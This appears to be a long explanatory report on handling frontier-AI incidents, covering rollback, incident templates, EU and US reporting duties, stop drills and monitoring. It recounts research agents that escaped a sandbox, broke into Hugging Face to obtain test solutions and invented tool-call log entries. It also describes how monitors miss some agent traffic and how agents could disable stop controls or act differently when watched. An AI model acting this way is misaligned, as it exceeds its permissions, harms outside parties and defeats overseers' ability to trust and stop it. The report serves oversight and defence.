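If a developer has trained a smaller model on a faulty model's answers, the smaller model can pick up the fault, and withdrawing the original won't repair it. Staff usually can't remove the effect of the bad examples from a finished model, so the safest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before those examples and train again without them. This can be expensive, and it is possible only if the developer kept the checkpoint and a record of where the training data came from.

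A rollback does not undo anything people have already done on the model's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the flattering version of GPT-4o validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If a user had quarrelled with a relative on its advice, restoring a more balanced version would not have mended the quarrel. OpenAI also found that the memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases. If a faulty model can save notes about its users, those notes remain after a rollback and need to be checked separately.

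Some actions cannot be reversed, so it helps to delay them. If a system holds an agent's outgoing payments and emails for ten minutes, for example, staff who stop the agent within that time can also keep them from being sent. For actions that have already gone through, staff can at least use a complete log to identify what to cancel, correct or compensate for.

### Verifying the stop and restarting

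A system can still be running with no activity on its dashboard, as the checkpoint of 29 July showed. Staff should test the stop by trying to launch a blocked job, log in with a revoked credential and send a request from a sandbox to an outside address. Each attempt should fail. They should also compare the computing power in use with the list of approved jobs. Someone who didn't carry out the stop should do these checks, since people tend to test the routes they remembered to close.

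A repair should prevent similar failures as well as a repeat of the same fault. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticised it for not considering more broadly how to prevent its systems from sending wrong orders. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July were also too narrow.

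After verification, the people with authority over a restart can approve it one job at a time, which requires written conditions for each job and a way to enforce them. Since July, OpenAI has decided separately whether to resume each workload, with restrictions on its environment, network access and prompts, plus monitoring and review. It didn't automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests to resume. Restarting this way is slow, but if something goes wrong, responders have fewer running jobs to search and a better idea of what changed.

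Systems can also restart without anyone's approval, for example when a scheduled job starts again overnight or an emergency block expires. Expiry dates help keep temporary measures from becoming permanent, but a block on a dangerous system should stay on past its date until someone signs for its removal. Staff should keep the frozen machines and copies until the review is over, even if the restart goes well, because the investigators may not yet know which of them they need.

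## Incident templates and reports to authorities

While responders are containing an incident, the staff who run the affected systems, outsiders whose data or machines an agent reached, and the authorities all need information about it. Incident templates are forms and messages that a company drafts in advance, with blanks for the facts. They save time, and they also make it harder to leave out an awkward fact, because people notice an empty box more easily than a missing sentence.

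### What to write beforehand

A company can settle much of a report in advance, including the recipients and their emergency contacts, the applicable law, the order of the questions and the person who signs. It can't know in advance what happened, why, who was harmed or whether the danger is over, so those fields should start as "unknown", never as "none".

Reassurances are risky to draft in advance, because a sentence like "We have no evidence that anyone accessed customer data" is true even if nobody has looked. A template can require the writer to add what staff searched, for example: "We checked the customer database's access logs for 1 to 12 September and found no reads by the agent. We have not yet checked the backups."

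| Template | Written beforehand | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Internal stop order | Recipients, standard steps, who may cancel the order | Model and checkpoint, scope, time, reason, name of the person giving the order |
| Notice to affected parties | Contact point, a way to check that the notice is genuine, general protective steps | What the agent reached and when, which of the recipient's data or credentials it used, what nobody knows yet |
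| First report to an authority | Company details, legal basis, questions, status labels | Every fact, its status and its source |
| Final report | Headings, list of evidence to attach, signatures | Cause, full timeline, failed safeguards, corrections to earlier reports |

A stop order should be unambiguous. For the db-7 incident it might read: "Revoke database write access for all agents. Keep their memory and logs. Ordered at 09:41 UTC by the incident lead. Reply by 09:51 with what you have stopped and what you could not stop." Without a required reply, the incident lead could take silence to mean that the order had been carried out.

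Notices to affected parties should go first to anyone who can still protect themselves, including customers, the owners of stolen credentials and the makers of any software whose flaws the agents used. For example, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that after the July incident, JFrog released a version of Artifactory whose notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. A useful notice gives account names, network addresses and times in UTC, so recipients can search their own logs.

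In the first report, the company tells an authority what it knows so far, and in the final report it explains the cause. The final report should also list every earlier statement that turned out to be wrong, with the old wording beside the new. Otherwise an official who acted on the first report may never notice the change.

### Reporting duties in the EU and the United States

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Article 73 of the Act imposes a separate duty on companies that sell high-risk systems. The American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which is the reporting section of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General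 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Required content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The model led, or probably led, to a listed harm | After the company becomes aware of its model's involvement: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, response, advice to authorities | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
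| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely. At most 15 days after awareness of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No list in the article; the first report may be incomplete | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
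| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short plain description, whether it involved internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same term as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same four items as in California | 1 January 2027 |
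| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition as in California | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Date, reasons, description; the state's form also asks about internal use | 1 January 2027 |

All three states also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours of discovering that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police.

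Article 73 is outside the chapter of the AI Act whose requirements the Digital Omnibus postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it should have little effect until the rules for those systems apply. Under the article, a provider must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that plans to retrain or rebuild a faulty system should therefore send its report first.

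New York repealed the original version of the Act and replaced it in 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor's signing memo had described a 72-hour limit that ran only from the developer's own determination, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended section adds the "reasonable belief" test, which makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by postponing that determination. The memo would also have let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that someone else had modified. Section 1422 has no such provision, but nothing in it prevents a developer from stating in the report that details are unknown.

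Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but this penalty doesn't apply to them.

No federal statute in the United States sets a comparable duty. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process. NIST and two other federal agencies published voluntary practices for incident response soon afterwards. By late November, Congress had not passed any of several bills with mandatory reporting, according to *United States* (Tam).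 *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft that would have companies report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state laws on incident reporting. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation on 18 November, though these don't change any reporting deadlines.

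#### Incidents outside the rules

The definitions in California and Illinois are narrow, since all but one of the kinds of incident they list involve injury, death or a catastrophe. California officials said the July break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The paper adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation afterwards.

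The American laws also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that includes smaller and openly available models. It cites a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading program that changed its strategy from device to device. A developer may never learn of an incident with a model that strangers run on their own computers. California accepts critical safety incident reports from the public through the same portal developers use, but this helps only if people know about it.

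### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that controls the pressure in a European city's heating network. Assume that the agent counts as a high-risk system and runs on the developer's own frontier model, and that all five sets of rules apply. The events are invented.

- Monday 7 February 2028, 02:10 UTC: A pipe bursts. Two people suffer burns, and part of the network is beyond repair.
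- Monday, 03:00: The heating company learns of the burst and the injuries.
- Tuesday, 10:00: The heating company tells the developer, and blames an old pipe.
- Wednesday, 15:00: An engineer at the developer finds in the log that the agent raised the pressure after a person had pressed the stop button. The same version runs in three other cities.
- Friday, 17:00: The developer's incident committee formally decides that this was a loss of control.

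Counting each day as 24 hours, the deadlines are:

| Rule | Event that starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73, strict reading | Heating company learns of the burst | Wednesday 9 February, 03:00 |
| 24-hour duty in the three states | Engineer finds a danger to other cities | Thursday 10 February, 15:00 |
| EU Code; Article 73, lenient reading | Engineer finds the agent's role | Friday 11 February, 15:00 |
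| New York and Illinois | Engineer finds facts that support a reasonable belief | Saturday 12 February, 15:00 |
| California | Engineer discovers the incident | Thursday 24 February, 15:00 |

The two readings of Article 73 differ because its deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. If the heating company's knowledge on Monday is enough, the developer's time ran out twelve hours before it learned that its agent was involved. The lenient reading seems more natural, since an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it, and on Monday nobody knew that one had. A developer can reduce the risk of missing the deadline by including a contract term that requires customers to report any serious failure within a few hours, whatever they think caused it.

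None of these texts explains how certain a company must be before it is "aware". For data breaches, the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on Personal Data Breach Notification* treats a company as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. It allows a short investigation first. By that standard, the developer became aware on Wednesday, when its engineer read the log. The committee's decision on Friday affects the deadline only if New York's law is read as letting the company choose its own starting point, in which case the report would be due on Monday 14 February.

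A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives the most time to companies that monitor their systems badly. OpenAI, for example, didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. If the Code's five-day limit applied to its unreleased research model, the deadline would have been 25 July, although OpenAI's alerts dated back to June. A company can correct for this by counting its own internal deadline from the first serious alert.

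### A first report with gaps

In the heating example, the developer could send one report to all the authorities on Wednesday evening. Every detail below is invented.

**Incident 2028-014, version 1, 9 February 2028, 18:00 UTC. Next update by 10 February, 18:00 UTC.**

| Question | Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | The pipe burst at 02:10 UTC on 7 February. | Confirmed | Pressure sensor |
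| Who suffered harm? | Two people have burns. | Confirmed | Hospital, through the heating company |
| | Whether anyone else has injuries. | Unknown | Heating company is checking |
| Which model? | Model M, checkpoint of 14 January. | Confirmed | Agent log |
| What led to it? | An operator pressed stop at 01:47. The agent raised the pressure at 01:52. | Confirmed | Control panel and valve logs |
| | The agent ignored the stop command. | Suspected | Order of the two events |
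| | The higher pressure burst the pipe. | Suspected | Nobody has examined the pipe yet |
| Why did it happen? | Why the agent raised the pressure. | Unknown | Investigation has begun |
| Is anyone still in danger? | Three other cities used the same version. | Confirmed | List of running copies |
| | The fault exists there too. | Suspected | Same checkpoint and settings |
| What have you done? | We stopped the agent in all four cities at 15:20 today. Staff now control the valves by hand. | Confirmed | Test command failed at each site |
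| What should the authority do? | Ask the three other operators to inspect their pipes. | Recommendation | |
| Why is it reportable? | Loss of control with bodily injury; disruption of critical infrastructure. | Suspected | Facts above |
| Did it involve internal use? | No, a customer was using the agent. | Confirmed | Contract |

Now suppose engineers find on Thursday that a faulty network device dropped the stop command before it reached the agent. Version 2 would strike through "The agent ignored the stop command" and add the new finding, marked as confirmed. The two facts in the row above would stay the same. If version 1 had stated as fact that the agent disobeyed a person, the company would have had to withdraw its most alarming claim, and officials might have wondered what else in the report was wrong.

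The status labels need definitions, or people will use them to express how worried they are. "Confirmed" could mean that a record from a source the agent couldn't alter supports the statement. "Suspected" could mean that some evidence supports it and nobody has ruled out the alternatives. The rules in the table don't prescribe such labels. The Code comes closest, since it tells companies to list in the report any required information they don't yet have.

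### Comparison with the OECD's fields

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a voluntary list of 29 items for incident reports in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). The list is sorted into eight groups and is meant to make reports from different countries comparable.

| OECD group | EU Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata, such as date and description | Yes | Yes |
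| Harm: type and severity | Yes | Only as far as the reasons for reporting require it |
| People and planet: who or what the incident affected | Yes | No separate item |
| Economic context, such as the industry | No separate item | No separate item |
| Data and input | Inputs that led to the incident, in the final report | No |
| AI model | Yes | No separate item |
| Task and output, including how autonomously the system acted | Outputs, in the final report | Only whether the incident involved internal use |

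A report could apparently satisfy the state lists without naming the model. The states can ask follow-up questions, but the listed items alone wouldn't show an official whether reports from two companies involved the same model. The Code is much better for finding causes, because its final report must include a root cause analysis, with any safeguards that failed or were circumvented, and related patterns such as near misses. The OECD's industry field would still be an easy addition, and it would let an authority notice, for example, a cluster of failures in heating networks. A company that builds its template from the Code, the OECD list and the question about internal use will have nearly everything any of these authorities wants.

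### How Hugging Face's account changed

Hugging Face's two reports on the July incident are a good example of publishing early and filling in the gaps later. The company issued its first notice on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) separates what the company had found from what it was still checking. It reports "no evidence" of tampering with public models, and makes the stronger claim that the company had verified that its published software packages were clean.

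The company published a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) and *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quote its main findings. The security company Elastic explains the change in the account of how the agents got in.

| Question | Notice of 16 July | Timeline of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was it? | Unknown: either a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one | A combination of OpenAI models |
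| Did it reach customer data? | Still under assessment | Yes, five customer datasets |
| How long did it last? | The agents moved between clusters "over a weekend" | 9 July, 02:28 UTC, to 13 July, 14:14 UTC, with about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems |
| How many actions? | More than 17,000 recorded events | About 17,600 recovered actions |
| How did the agents get in? | Two ways of running code through a malicious dataset | One flaw that revealed files and another that ran code |
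| What did they want? | No explanation | Probably the solutions to the hacking test |

The notice was mostly accurate. The activity extended beyond the weekend, but about 66% of the actions fell on Saturday and Sunday, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The least accurate passage was about which model was involved. Hugging Face admitted that it didn't know, but then offered only two possibilities, and neither matched the actual model, an unreleased research model running inside its developer's own laboratory. It is safer to report a fact as unknown than to list the likely answers as if they were the only ones.

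Customers had the most to gain from the early notice. They couldn't yet find out whether the agents had reached their data, but Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, which would have helped much less eleven days later.

Hugging Face also found that fast reporting depends on having tools ready. It first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days. A company that has to report within 72 hours should check beforehand that its analysis tools will process logs containing attack commands.

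### Late and incomplete reports

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. No reporting deadline could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to report the access, depending on when in August it found out. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have set a deadline of 3 September at the latest.

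Australia had no such rule for AI developers. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it accepted a review's 18 recommendations, which included considering compulsory reports with fixed deadlines. It also announced plans for a law that would require rapid notification. The government has published no draft, so the deadline and the definition of an incident are still undecided.

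An American case from before the current AI laws is more troubling, because the company reported on time but left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

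The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required Cruise to report such a crash within a day of learning of it and to send an update after ten days. Cruise sent both reports, but neither mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the crash but did not describe what happened after the impact, relying on the video to inform the officials. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video.

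California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for giving the regulator a false record.

Cruise's template called for a description of the crash, which a writer could end at the first impact. A more specific question, such as "What did the system do between the first harm and the moment it stopped completely?", would have forced the company to describe the dragging or lie about it. For an AI agent, the same question would cover whatever it did after the first alert. Having someone from the response team sign the report would also help, since the people who write to regulators may not have seen the evidence.

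### Are early reports worth the trouble?

Some companies would rather finish their investigation before telling anyone, partly because early reports are often wrong and an authority may act on the mistake. An official who read that the heating agent had disobeyed a stop command might order every similar agent in the country offline. But if the company had waited, the three other cities would have kept running the same agent in the meantime. Labels and version numbers don't prevent mistakes, but the official can use them to see which statements are too weak to support a drastic order. Hugging Face's experience suggests that a careful first notice written within days can be mostly right, although one well-run case isn't enough to show how often this works.

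Legal exposure is a more serious concern, since a report that admits a loss of control could help someone sue. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California and Illinois prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. These protections don't clearly stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its report in a lawsuit, and Piper Alderman notes that Australia's announcement doesn't address limits on how the government may use what companies disclose. Lawmakers who want candid reports should add such limits. Even so, Cruise paid penalties for leaving the dragging out of its report, and marking it as confirmed would have avoided that particular liability.

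Confidentiality may also prevent other developers from learning much from an incident, unless the company publishes its own account, as Hugging Face did. CalMatters (2025) explains that California's legislators can receive the reports, but passages may be removed as trade secrets. From 2027, the public will get an annual summary with anonymised and combined figures.

The state reports need not distract responders, because they require only three or four short answers, which the note-taker can draft from the incident record. The number of recipients is a bigger burden. The heating example has six: the AI Office, a national authority, and four offices in three American states. One master report with a short cover page for each recipient keeps this manageable. The three state laws would also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead, once one exists and the state has approved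 it.

Staged reporting works only if companies file the later reports. The Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the incident-reporting sections of the three state laws, a developer that discovers new information "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to, so a first report that turns out to be wrong could stay on file uncorrected. States could fix this by changing "may" to "must". Until they do, a company can commit itself by putting the date of its next update at the top of its first report.

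## Testing whether the logs and the stop procedure work

When an OpenAI agent got past the DNS filter on 20 September, the alert reached the staff, but the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI apparently discovered this during a real escape, though a drill could have revealed it at much less risk. A company can test its preparations in several ways, and each misses different problems.

| Test | What people do | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
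|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Talk through an invented incident around a table | Unclear authority, missing contacts, disagreement about what is serious | Whether any switch works |
| Live stop drill | Stop real running copies, preferably without advance warning to responders | Copies missing from the list, expired passwords, actual response times | How the procedure copes when part of it is broken |
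| Fault injection | Break one part on purpose, such as a monitor or the link to the stop control | Whether defaults and backups take over | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
| Log check | Compare the log with events the testers already know about | Missing, false or altered entries | Whether anyone would have read the log in time |

For the database agents in the db-7 example, a discussion exercise might show that nobody knows who may revoke write access at three in the morning. In a live drill, testers could start ten harmless copies, one of them from a script outside the normal job system, and tell the responders to stop them all. If the responders stop only nine, their list of running copies is incomplete. Testers could then inject a fault by disconnecting the stop control from the model servers. If the servers run on a one-minute lease, all the copies should stop within a minute.

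Drills can themselves cause damage, as Knight Capital's recovery test did in 2011. Starting with spare copies is sensible, but a company that never drills on its production systems doesn't know whether it can stop them.

### Three checks for logs

The most useful check is to reconstruct a known event from the log alone. One team runs an agent through a script of 50 actions, including memory writes, a handover to another agent and an attempt that the system refuses. Another team, which hasn't seen the script, writes an account of the run using only the log. If the account contains 46 of the 50 actions, the team has found 92% of them. Which four are missing matters more than the percentage. If all four are memory writes, the log probably misses memory writes in real incidents too.

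Testers should also tamper with a copy of the log. They can change one character, delete an entry from the middle, swap two entries, remove the last entry, or change an entry and recompute every later hash. Verification should fail each time and succeed on an untouched copy. The shortened log and the recomputed chain are the most likely to pass by mistake, because detecting them requires an entry count or a root hash stored elsewhere. Testers can also leave an altered copy where the routine check should find it, to see whether anyone gets an alarm.

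The remaining check compares the log with an independent source. Suppose an agent's log lists 900 database commands, the database's own list has 800, and 720 appear in both. The agent's log contains 90% of the commands the database recorded and is missing the other 80. The 180 commands that appear only in the agent's log also need explaining, since the agent may have invented them, as some agents did with tool calls in July.

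If all the entries are genuine and the two records miss commands independently, the true total is about 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. The two records together contain 980, so about 20 commands are in neither. If an agent had found a way around both records, the misses would not be independent, and far more than 20 commands could be missing from both.

### Measuring the response

Four times describe how well a response went:

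- time to detect, from the first unauthorised act to the first alert
- time to decide, from the alert to the order to stop
- time to stop, from the order until the last copy has ended
- time to restore, from the order until people can safely use the system again.

The July figures below come from the timestamps in OpenAI's report, and the September ones from the press accounts of that incident.

| Measure | July incident | 20 September |
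|---|---|---|
| Detect | 11.5 days, from internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July | Up to 15 minutes |
| Decide | At most 5 hours 34 minutes | Unclear |
| Stop the last copy | Nine to ten days, until 29 July | About two and a half hours, including the decision |
| Restore | Varies by job | 11 days, until training resumed |

If OpenAI had counted only to the first stop in July, its response would have appeared to take hours, and the checkpoint it overlooked until 29 July would not have affected the result. The detection time also depends on the starting event, since staff had seen agents reach the internet in late May and had an alert on 27 June. In a drill, the testers choose the starting moment and know it exactly. They should publish the slowest result along with the typical one, since an agent can do most of its damage in the slowest case.

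### What a series of successful drills proves

Suppose a company runs 30 independent drills and the stop works every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

After 30 perfect drills, the failure rate could still be about 10%. A control that fails one time in ten would pass all 30 drills about 4% of the time, and one that fails one time in twenty would pass them 21% of the time. Bringing the upper bound on the failure rate below 1% takes 299 drills without a failure, or almost 25 years of monthly drills. A single failure in 30 drills raises the bound to about 15%.

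Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment such as emergency valves, offers another calculation. It concerns hidden failures, meaning faults that nobody notices until someone needs the control, such as an expired password. If hidden failures occur λ times a year and staff test the control every *T* years, the average probability that it fails when needed is about

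λ*T*/2.

The probability of a hidden failure is close to zero just after a test and grows to about λ*T* just before the next one, where λ is the rate of hidden failures and *T* is the time between tests. The average is therefore about λ*T*/2. With 0.2 hidden failures a year, yearly testing gives 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1, and monthly testing gives 0.2 × (1/12) / 2 ≈ 0.008. The control would therefore fail in about one emergency out of 10 if staff test it yearly, and one out of 120 if they test it monthly.

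The formula assumes that failures arise at a constant rate and that λ*T* is small. It also assumes that every test finds every hidden failure, that staff repair failures as soon as they are found, and that emergencies occur at random times. Incomplete tests can change the result a great deal. Suppose the monthly test finds only 80% of hidden failures because it never covers copies outside the main cluster. The rest arise at 0.04 a year, and if only a full drill every five years finds them, they add 0.04 × 5 / 2 = 0.1. The total is then about 0.107, slightly worse than with a complete test once a year.

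The figure of 0.2 is also invented. Valve manufacturers can estimate λ from long experience, whereas OpenAI's Control Room dates only from November 2026.

### How an AI system can break the assumptions

An agent may disable a stop control to keep working, so the control's failure and the emergency can have the same cause. A valve's failure, by contrast, isn't caused by the emergency. If agents disabled the stop control in a quarter of emergencies, it would fail in at least that share of them, even with monthly testing.

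Agents may also behave differently in a drill. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. An agent that stops when told to in an obvious exercise might not do so during a real task. Drills are therefore more informative if they use ordinary jobs.

Drills that all use the same model on the same cluster are not independent, because one shared fault could defeat every stop. Thirty such drills may provide little more evidence than one, and their results may no longer apply once the company introduces a new model. OpenAI's report warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

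The two formulas are therefore useful for accidental faults, but their results are too optimistic for an agent that resists. To prepare for such an agent, a company needs drills in which skilled people or another model try to keep the agent running. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its detection controls, and is working towards having AI agents continuously attack its defences. Such tests can find weaknesses, but they can't establish a failure rate for a future model that may be better than the testers at defeating the controls.

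### What developers and governments have published

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays October 2026 reporting by Axios, describes leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies working through scenarios in which an AI system disrupts banks, telecommunications or power and water supplies. An OpenAI spokesperson said that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", so these appear to be discussion exercises. The article gives no results, such as which decisions took too long or what the companies changed afterwards.

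Developers' published accounts of the 2026 incidents don't include results from live stop drills. OpenAI's July report, for example, describes plans for testing but gives no drill results. Companies may have run drills and kept the results private, partly because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. But they could publish the number of drills, the number of failures and the slowest time without describing the weaknesses. The 35 seconds that OpenAI gives for Control Room would be more informative alongside those numbers.

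Government results from 2025 and 2026 are also hard to find. China issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, they set four severity levels and ask providers to prepare before an emergency and assess their own response afterwards. The guidelines don't show how well any provider has performed.

In an older US exercise, held in June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for four hours to discuss a simulated incident with an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. The agency called it the federal government's first such exercise. It was meant to help write a playbook for sharing information. The HS Today account includes praise from participants but no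 findings.

### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have caught the July agents?

OpenAI states that the monitoring it had in place by August would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the July agents wrote about their schemes at length. The company's earlier monitoring of reasoning text had concentrated on internal coding agents rather than research jobs, so applying the monitor to the July agents' transcripts might have been enough to trigger an alert.

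However, the claim is the developer's retrospective estimate, and its timing is odd. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted data from a Hugging Face production worker at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert half an hour after they reached the internet would have come 76 hours before the breach. The press version of the claim puts the alert half an hour after the agents left the sandbox and "more than 30 hours" before the breach. That fits better with a start on the night of 9 July, when an agent that controlled its virtual machine got past the network controls. Both figures are minimums, so OpenAI may just have been cautious. Otherwise, the monitors missed almost two days of internet access, or the company didn't count it.

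Replaying the attack also doesn't measure how often the system raises false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would have caught the July agents too, so outsiders need to know how many ordinary runs the system flags. A replay also can't show whether people would have stopped the run when paged, which they didn't do on 27 June.

Monitoring may also miss some agent traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test of the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports Rein and Kaufman's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of certain internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor caught 95% of the dangerous runs it read, and dangerous runs were as likely as others to be eligible, it would catch 71% to 89% of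 all dangerous runs. OpenAI has since expanded the system and says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated those fixes.

A better test would use a fixed version of the monitor. Outsiders could mix the July transcripts with ordinary runs and with incidents the designers had never seen, then count the monitor's misses and false alarms. They could then plant a harmless violation in a live run, without telling staff when, and measure how long the run continued. The 20 September incident was an accidental version of this live test. The quick alert supports OpenAI's claim about detection, but the failed shutdown is a reason not to assume that early detection would have prevented the breach.

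### What outside auditors can verify

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that a developer should not certify its own account of an incident as final, and that an independent evaluator needs secure access to the evidence and authority to recommend safeguards. Xiyue calls this an early-stage proposal. The same reasoning applies to drills, since a company has an interest in passing its own tests.

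With enough access, an auditor could choose the day of a drill, check the logs against hashes held outside the company, and compare the list of running copies with the computing bill. They could also check a random sample of alerts to see whether staff met the 30-minute limit. But an auditor can't sample alerts that the monitor failed to raise, and a good result may not carry over to the next model. Model evaluations have a similar problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results show much beyond the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

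From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit checks whether a company does what the rules and its own documents require. If those documents say only that the company can shut down its models, an auditor might confirm that a control exists without seeing anyone use it. A promise of monthly drills, with a maximum time to stop the last copy of a model, would give the auditor something to measure. Yearly audits can't replace frequent drills, because a control that breaks the day after an audit could stay broken for a year.

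Voluntary arrangements have started sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

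METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the pledge. Reuters described it on 15 October in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
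|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible, insecure or proprietary |
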